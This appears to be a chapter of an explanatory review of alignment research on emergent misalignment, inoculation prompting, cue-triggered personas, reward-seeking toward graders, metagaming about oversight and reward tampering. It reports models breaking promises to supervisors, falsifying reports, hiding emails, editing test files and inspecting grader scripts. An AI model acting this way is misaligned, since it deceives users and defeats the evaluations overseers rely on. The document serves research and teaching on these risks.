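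*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading too much into how quickly such changes reverse. The researchers fine-tuned one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Risky advice made it broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. Training on 40 safe examples then appeared to repair it, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. The apparent robustness of the repair therefore depended heavily on the difference in answer length.

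### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Changing the prompts can also change what a model learns from the same answers. In a control experiment, Betley's team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned in the standard tests.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a general method along these lines. Developers add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. In the simplest demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits and carries them over to other questions. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always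 speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

They also tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, exploits of flawed scoring, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The last dataset contains only harmless answers, such as one expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

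Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. For example, suppose the log-odds that the model answers in Spanish are w + c, where w applies to every conversation and c applies only when the prompt tells it to use Spanish. At the start w is −4, so without the instruction the model uses Spanish 2% of the time. The instruction adds 7, which raises the log-odds to 3 and the share of Spanish answers to 95%. Training continues until the model answers in Spanish 99% of the time, which requires log-odds of 4.6.

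If the training prompts lack the instruction, w has to rise to 4.6, and the model will answer in Spanish everywhere. If they include it, w + c has to rise by only 1.6. Gradient descent splits this equally, so w and c each rise by 0.8 and w ends at −3.2. The model then answers in Spanish 4% of the time when the instruction is absent.

In this calculation, even an irrelevant sentence would help somewhat. Its c starts at 0 and absorbs half of the required change, leaving w at 0.3 and the share of Spanish at 57%. In real networks, irrelevant text seems to absorb less of the change. In the insecure-code experiment, Tan and colleagues tried a sentence that was worded much like an effective one but didn't mention flaws in the code, and it did not prevent broad misalignment.

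A prompt's effect depends on the model's earlier training. Tan's team taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as the explicit instruction did, although the sentence mentions no language. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

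Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four faults: code that passes only the visible test, a false rule for scoring restaurant reviews, agreement with users who are wrong, and abusive replies. Every training example in the coding experiment contained the fault, but with two of the four prompts tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. The researchers think it still learned from the faulty examples to follow instructions and write proper code.

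The method was sensitive to wording. A prompt telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than one telling it to "respond" that way. To help choose prompts, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each one brought out the fault before training. In four comparisons, the correlation between this measure and the prompt's later effectiveness ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

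A fifth comparison failed because none of the prompts made the untrained coding model cheat, even though several of them worked. This seems to conflict with the idea that a prompt works by making the fault unsurprising. But sampling may be too crude a measure, because a prompt might make a faulty program a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a sample of the model's answers.

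These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning at Anthropic. Models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that such exploits were allowed cut this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train its Claude models.

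The reward function in this experiment gave the same reward for exploits with or without the added prompt. MacDiarmid's team proposes that pretraining had linked cheating with bad character, and that permitting the cheating breaks the link. If they are right, what a language model learns from a reward depends partly on the kind of character it associates with the rewarded act.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

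In the calculation with w and c, inoculation leaves the model almost certain to speak Spanish whenever it is given the instruction again. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with misalignment, and found that much looser reminders of the instruction can also bring it back.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched the life of Adolf Hitler, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a test question used this format, the trained model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. They then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, and four of those nine never produced it in the test.

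When the researchers restored the added prompt, the nine successful models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", although with that prompt some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. Broader misalignment followed the same pattern much more weakly. Its rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% once the prompt returned. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording revived it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as typical rates.

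Standard tests can also miss misalignment in models trained without inoculation. When the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25% when the team asked the model to write its answers as Python text.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training lowers its loss partly by changing the model's general tendencies and partly by tying behaviour to features of the context. These parts correspond to w and c. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds evidence about which contexts count as similar. The closer a prompt's internal activations were to those of the inoculation prompt, the more strongly it revived the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted the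 effect better than similarity between the texts did. A prompt with the opposite meaning can share many words and activations with the original, which may be why it works as a trigger.

Attempts to build a better barrier have partly succeeded. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to a stage before the final fine-tuning and marked the bad data with an invented word. Every tested prompt containing this word still raised misalignment, and negating the prompt often did not help.

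Dubiński's team examined two features of Anthropic's training that might explain its better results. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote itself under the training prompt. To imitate this, the team had GPT-4.1 give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned it on those answers. When the team restored the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's answers. Prompts that were only similar in wording had no effect. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

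Written reasoning may also help, because it can state an innocent motive, such as playing along with the user's game. When the team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's false answers without reasoning, restoring the prompt led to misaligned answers 18.4% of the time. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning, and 6.3% when the team generated answers with reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else about those answers or their format.

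The triggers in these experiments are accidental, but a capable model could also distinguish contexts deliberately. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how a model that recognises when it is being trained could comply during training, keeping its loss small and so preserving its earlier preferences.

### Good answers that teach cheating

Inoculation adds a prompt during training and removes it afterwards. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, reversed the procedure. They generated answers with a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the honest answers, and trained the model on them without the prompt.

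The tasks were programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so a model could pass every test only by tailoring its program to the error. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-4o-mini did this 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any remaining cheats, mostly with an automated judge. They also checked answers by hand and found two or three cheats that the judge had missed. The final dataset contained 146 examples.

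After training on these examples, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in place during training, cheating decreased, as expected from training on honest answers. The two training sets contained the same answers and differed only in the prompt.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded each program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In some, the model considered tailoring its program and then decided against it. Such thoughts are unsurprising after the encouraging prompt, but training without that prompt has to make the model more likely to have them unprompted. In the earlier calculation, the whole change is in w. A model that thinks about cheating more often may then cheat more often, even though every example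 it trained on ended with an honest program.

The answers might also have carried hidden statistical traces of the prompt that only the same model would pick up. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the 146 examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it, so hidden traces specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot be the whole explanation.

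Two opposing effects may explain the mixed results for other models. Training on these examples makes a model consider cheating more often, but also makes it more likely to decide against it. If a model seldom considers cheating, the first effect can outweigh the second. If it already cheats often, training can't make it consider cheating much more, so the examples' honest endings matter more. One reader expected longer training to eventually reduce cheating even in GPT-4o-mini.

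The researchers don't think mismatched prompts explain why today's leading models exploit flaws in their training tasks. They tested only this kind of task and a multiple-choice version of it. The same technique can also make models resist misbehaving, even when their instructions allow it. Dubiński and colleagues describe a later paper in which Azarbal's team generated answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trained models on those answers under prompts that permit it.

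Alex Turner, who had suggested the experiment, thought the result supported the view in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training strengthens whatever led to the reward. A judge that looked only at the final programs would have given the training data a perfect score, yet the model learned something the judge would have penalised. Another reader thought the result supported a narrower claim. The reasoning is part of the text that training makes more likely, so we should expect the model to reason that way more often. Turner's essay was about computations inside the network. Gradient descent strengthens whichever computations most easily make the same words more likely, and these may not be the ones that first produced them.

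The reader's distinction matters for models trained on answers without visible reasoning. One commenter proposed repeating the experiment with only the final programs and guessed that most of the extra cheating would disappear. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable, but the team had not yet run it.

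## When a model pursues the grader's approval

A language model that thinks about the tests before writing a program may be trying to make the program work, or it may be working out what its grader will accept. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The paper also counts evaluators in tests and monitors after release as graders, so a model can be reward-seeking in this sense even when it isn't being trained.

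Specification gaming differs from reward-seeking because it describes what a model does, not why. A coding model may have learned to add a line that skips every difficult test without representing a grader at all, while a reward-seeker with a careful grader may do only honest work. Suppose the sensor in the laundry basket counts a garment whenever the robot bumps into the basket. A robot that has learned a habit of bumping the basket is gaming its specification, and it keeps doing so after an engineer repairs the sensor, until further training removes the habit. A reward-seeking robot stops bumping the basket as soon as it learns of the repair.

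Some reward-seekers would value approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues call this terminal reward-seeking, and it is the signal match from the start of the report. An instrumental reward-seeker wants approval because it serves another aim, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Carlsmith's schemer is an example, and it has no signal match. The two behave alike as long as a grader is watching and its verdict matters. Once the verdict can no longer affect anything the instrumental reward-seeker cares about, it has no reason to keep pleasing the grader. The definition and the measurements based on it cover both kinds.

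### Why varied training does not rule it out

In the coin game, each new kind of level removed some goals from the training-compatible set. "Do whatever earns reward" always stays in the set, because it calls for whatever the designers reward in the new level. Adding a test flat with a blue basket rules out the white-container goal, but a robot that wants to raise the number on the display learns that blue baskets count too. If the manufacturer starts to penalise picking up clean pullovers, that robot leaves them on the floor because picking them up would lower the number.

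This holds only if the agent predicts its reward correctly. A robot that wrongly thinks nobody is scoring it may do badly and lose reward. But the resulting update can correct that prediction without changing the robot's motive, so the robot comes to assume someone is always scoring it. Højmark and colleagues write that training cannot penalise a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader. They expect the same problem when developers train against bad behaviour, since the model may learn only what the grader wants in that kind of situation.

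A goal can be compatible with full reward in training and still be an unlikely result of that training. A model can also earn full reward without any concept of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every training situation. Penalties for long reasoning or for diverging from the starting model may disfavour a policy that has to work out what the grader wants each time. An argument that training will produce a reward-seeking policy therefore has to explain why gradient descent would favour that policy over the others.

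### Agents that take control of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward follows the paper, the second hypothesis is right, and the agent gets the most reward by keeping the paper there and stopping anyone from taking it away.

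The argument needs six assumptions about an advanced agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and weighs what an experiment costs against what it would learn.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intend.
4. Telling the hypotheses apart costs it little.
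5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This includes gaining control of its own reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable agents in a contest that it is possible to win, so people could not be sure of stopping it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that such an agent would probably interfere with how its reward is provided, with catastrophic results, because it would compete with people for the resources needed to protect the camera.

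The main objection is that the agent in this argument already plans to maximise reward and is uncertain only about where reward comes from. Policy-gradient training does not build in such a planner. If training has produced a network whose goal is tidy floors, that network has no reason to try the sheet of paper, however good it is at forming hypotheses. The argument therefore describes what a capable reward-seeker would do, but does not show that training produces one. The third assumption is also doubtful for language models, because pretraining gives them many strong biases.

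### When training might select for it

A toy model from 2026 tackles the missing step. It treats every attempt at a task as either reward-seeking, meaning that the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on it, or ordinary. If a share p of the attempts is reward-seeking, and these succeed at rate A while ordinary ones succeed at rate B, the expected reward is

R = pA + (1 − p)B

Training follows the slope of R. The share is a probability, so the toy model describes it by its log-odds, as with the robot that chose between two actions. The slope with respect to the log-odds of p is

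p(1 − p)(A − B)

With a share of 0.01 and success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. At a share of 0.5 it would be 0.075, 25 times as much. Reward-seeking grows slowly at first, even where it succeeds much more often, because the model rarely does it.

Meanwhile, ordinary attempts improve. The slope with respect to the log-odds of B is (1 − p)B(1 − B), or about 0.25, more than 80 times the push on the share. If both log-odds change in proportion to their slopes, with the same constant of proportionality, and A stays at 0.8, the share rises from 1% to only 1.01% by the time ordinary attempts also succeed 80% of the time. The push on the share is then zero because A equals B.

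Varied training can reverse this outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and the model must learn ordinary skill separately for each, but any increase in its tendency to think about reward carries over fully to all the others. The pushes on the share then add up to about 3, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary skill in any one task. The share passes one half while ordinary attempts still succeed only about 52% of the time. With 100 tasks, it would reach only about 5% before ordinary attempts caught up. Reward-seeking needs more varied training to win if its starting share is lower.

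Variety had the opposite effect in the coin game, where it made the intended goal more likely. The result depends on the assumptions about transfer, however. Simulations in which tasks differed in difficulty and similarity gave the same pattern only when reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as ordinary skill. Ordinary skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also transfer between tasks. One reader pointed out that reward-seeking may depend on ordinary skill, since a model that knows exactly what the grader wants must still be able to write the program. In that case A cannot stay far ahead of B. The toy model's author advises against taking its details too seriously until someone has measured these quantities in small language models.

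The starting share matters most. It is practically zero in an agent with random weights, but pretraining may give a language model a small but nonzero share.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model follows its grader by telling it what the grader rewards and seeing what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also included what looked like a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

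Such tests are unreliable, because a model may not believe the prompt or may recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers offered GPT-5.5 a choice between a coding style that the grader preferred and one that users preferred, it noted that the contrast looked like a test and chose the users' style. It may have done so out of loyalty to users, or because it guessed that the evaluator wanted to see that choice.

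The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents. They wrote a description of a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automated code grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to ordinary loops. A language model extracted single facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. The documents described only what the grader preferred and never showed an AI model acting on the preference, because the trained model might then have copied the behaviour without trying to satisfy the grader.

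A model that starts writing list comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may want to please the grader, or it may infer that users like them too. In early trials, the researchers used a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required list comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using list comprehensions. The effect was about the same size whichever authority the documents described, so teaching the model one such belief was not enough to show whom it was trying to please.

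In the final method, the grader always has an opponent. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents that reverse the two. They then count how often each copy's work shows the feature:

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

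If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, no matter how often it uses list comprehensions, and one that follows D instead of the grader has a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead of percentages when averaging over several features, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can move only a few percentage points further in that direction. A rise from 50% to 70% is five times as large in percentage points as a rise from 95% to 99%, but in log-odds the second rise is larger (1.65 versus 0.85).

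### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, from successive stages of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its abilities, before any safety training. They tested three features of coding style: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches errors or stops at them. The authorities were the grader, the worldwide community of users, OpenAI's leadership and, for comparison, an invented European law. To cover six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions, the team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

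Averaged over these tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew against all three opponents between the early and late checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and mixed on two of the four main task sets, and the researchers don't know why.

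Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model could finish its program only by using one particular editing tool, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

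| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise in about nine runs out of ten, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than usual. The researchers suspect that this is because honesty and promises come up in all the documents.

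The model's written reasoning sometimes shows the calculation. In one run, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal. It then made the promise and broke it. The researchers say they selected such examples. In a second task, which pressures the model to falsify a report to regulators, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

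### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please one of the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, the largest gaps always favoured the authority that the model was trained to please. For instance, the grader version favoured the grader over users by 81 points on list comprehensions. On the other three task sets, the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original model's preference for the grader, which training had to overcome, and note that the gaps did move towards users. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

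The team got a better check by testing two models it had not trained. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce models that edit the test files instead of solving the problem. The average grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points for the version based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the version based on Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's independent impression was that the gpt-oss-120b version had absorbed the training more deeply. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so these models had learned more than how to edit them.

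The evidence of growth comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to refine their documents and training recipe at length before the method worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the documents failed to convince it. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways, which the team did not check for broadly. If the documents about one authority are more believable, they could bias the results towards that authority. Højmark and colleagues argue that this cannot explain a change between checkpoints, because all of them trained on the same documents. But it could if later checkpoints found the documents about the grader easier to believe or recall. The team examined explanations of this kind, including better learning of the documents and longer reasoning, and found none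 that accounted for the growth.

Another weakness of the coding style tests is that the person who sets the problem expresses no view about quotation marks, so a model that follows the grader's taste isn't disobeying anyone in the conversation. One reader of the study also found it odd that a company's leadership would have a strict policy on loops. Both points apply less to the promise, where the model deceives the supervisor it is talking to. The same reader suspected that safety training would make a model more loyal to its developers, but the original gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and still sided with the grader.

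Another critic accepts the findings but doubts that they describe the models people use. This critic works with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol every day and hardly ever sees it cheat. Yet when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested it before its release, the rate of cheating was the highest METR had detected in any public model with its usual test set-up. The critic suggests that models pursue a score in tasks that look graded but not elsewhere. Only habits would then remain in ordinary use, such as irritating phrases that a grader once liked and that persist even when users explain why they dislike them.

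The grader gap is a good way to distinguish pursuit of the grader's approval from a reflex. A reflex stays the same when the model's beliefs about the grader change, so it produces no gap. The late o3 checkpoint did change its behaviour, at least in tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, not of the model as a whole. Bronson Schoen, a member of the team, replied to the critic that other heavy users do see frequent cheating in everyday coding work. If the critic is right, a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that nobody is grading it, and could change when a long, automated job looks like a test.

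### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers had already studied the written reasoning from the same o3 training run. They looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player may use knowledge that their character could not have. Metagaming can occur without reward-seeking, as when a model thinks about its grader and then ignores it. The reverse can happen when a model follows a grader that the task itself describes.

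Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and ability. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, because in the task about falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also used its own vocabulary, including "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever might be judging it.

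Although metagaming increased, the rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started in a task that tempts the model to lie to a safety board. Successful exploits also remained very rare in training, so thoughts about graders seem to have spread without much reward from cheating. They may have helped the model with honest work, for example by prompting it to check an unusual case that a hidden test might cover. This would fit the toy model, in which reward-seeking spreads wherever it raises the success rate, but the study does not test that explanation.

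Later safety training had uneven effects. In the task about falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test that gives the model a reason to hide its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the first result is ambiguous, since the model may have learned to act well for good reasons or merely to stop writing about oversight. The researchers warn that training directly against thoughts about oversight could teach a model to hide them.

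The critic who distinguished reflexes from pursuit also objected to the concept of metagaming, arguing that a model receives only text and has no way to determine which facts its examiner regards as part of the scenario. The critic added that if a model is asked whether the conversation is part of a test, thinking about tests is just answering the question. Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition but held that some cases are clear, such as a model deciding not to cheat on a test of ability because a monitor might notice.

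Researchers can also look for such thoughts inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the activations that represent the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation affects its behaviour. But the changes were mostly superficial, such as changes to habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged.

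### Exploits after reasoning training

It is easier to count how often a model games its specification than to determine its motives. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers and users don't want. In one, a customer-service model must end each conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link for a rude customer than for a friendly one. In another, the model sorts a user's emails and finds one from a colleague who recommends a better email assistant. The researchers compared how often the model hid this email with how often it hid a similar one about a different product.

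To see what training contributes, they tested four pairs of open models. The second model in each pair was the first after reinforcement learning on problems that call for long reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming. The second model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already trained on other models' reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, exploits rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. A starting rate of 10% would therefore rise to about 40% in the coding settings and 14% in the others.

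Part of this increase reflects greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything. The researchers also could not tell whether the later models had earned reward for exploits in training or had acquired a style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely. Thinking longer had a small effect. Every model tested at two levels of effort gamed more at the higher one, though the error bars overlapped for half of them. But two Claude models gamed at least as often without written reasoning as with it. If their exploits had come mainly from written calculations about the grader, they should have gamed least without written reasoning, so some of their gaming looks like habit.

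Instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, all but one gamed less, and that model had rarely gamed to begin with. They note that developers would not usually know which exploits to forbid. Inoculation prompts instead permit the exploit during training.

### Turner's revised position

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal. Responding to apparent counterexamples in 2025, he said that most reports of reward hacking describe specification gaming, such as a model writing the expected answers into its program. His claim was about reward optimisation, in which a system tries to increase the reward for its own sake.

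He did retract his argument that agents have learned nothing about reward early in training, when their main goals form, because it overlooked what language models learn in pretraining. He also thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022 for two other reasons. Models are trained on text that describes clever AI systems as always wanting reward, and they may come to act that way. Developers could also probably create a reward-optimising model easily if they wanted to.

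Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser unprompted. For the last claim he cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a Claude model a series of increasingly serious opportunities for gaming, ending with the chance to rewrite its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The model was much weaker than those of 2026, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. The result also covers only tampering. Turner acknowledged that an agent can optimise reward without tampering, and that nobody had data on this because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating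 text about AI, or pursuing some other goal.

The grader gap supplies some of the missing data because it shows whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. But Turner denied that the model values approval for its own sake, and the gap does not show whether he is right.

He also stated what would prove him wrong. A published result must show a system that, when it has to choose between getting more reward and completing the task, chooses the reward in over 70% of cases across varied tasks. The tendency must come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them.

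The 2026 results do not meet this test. The o3 training run probably satisfies the condition about standard training, and the late checkpoint came close to the required choice when it left its task unfinished because the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. But the team tested honesty in only two tasks, and a model might keep a promise for reasons other than reward. Most importantly, the model changed its work to suit the grader and did not interfere with the scoring. In other tests, Højmark and colleagues found o3 checkpoints searching for the grader or opening its script in up to a third of runs, which shows a strong interest in how the grader works but is not the same as changing its output.

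The condition about tampering makes the test stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which requires only that the model choose reward over the task. A model could put its grader's wishes above those of its users and developers in every task and still not count against his prediction, as long as it never tampered with the scoring. His claim can therefore still hold after the 2026 results, though they weaken the reassurance many readers took from it. He also predicted that if such a system does appear, what it had read about AI will turn out to be part of the cause. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the result in a model trained without such text, or show in some other way that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. The o3 checkpoints and the open models in these studies had all learned about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning began.
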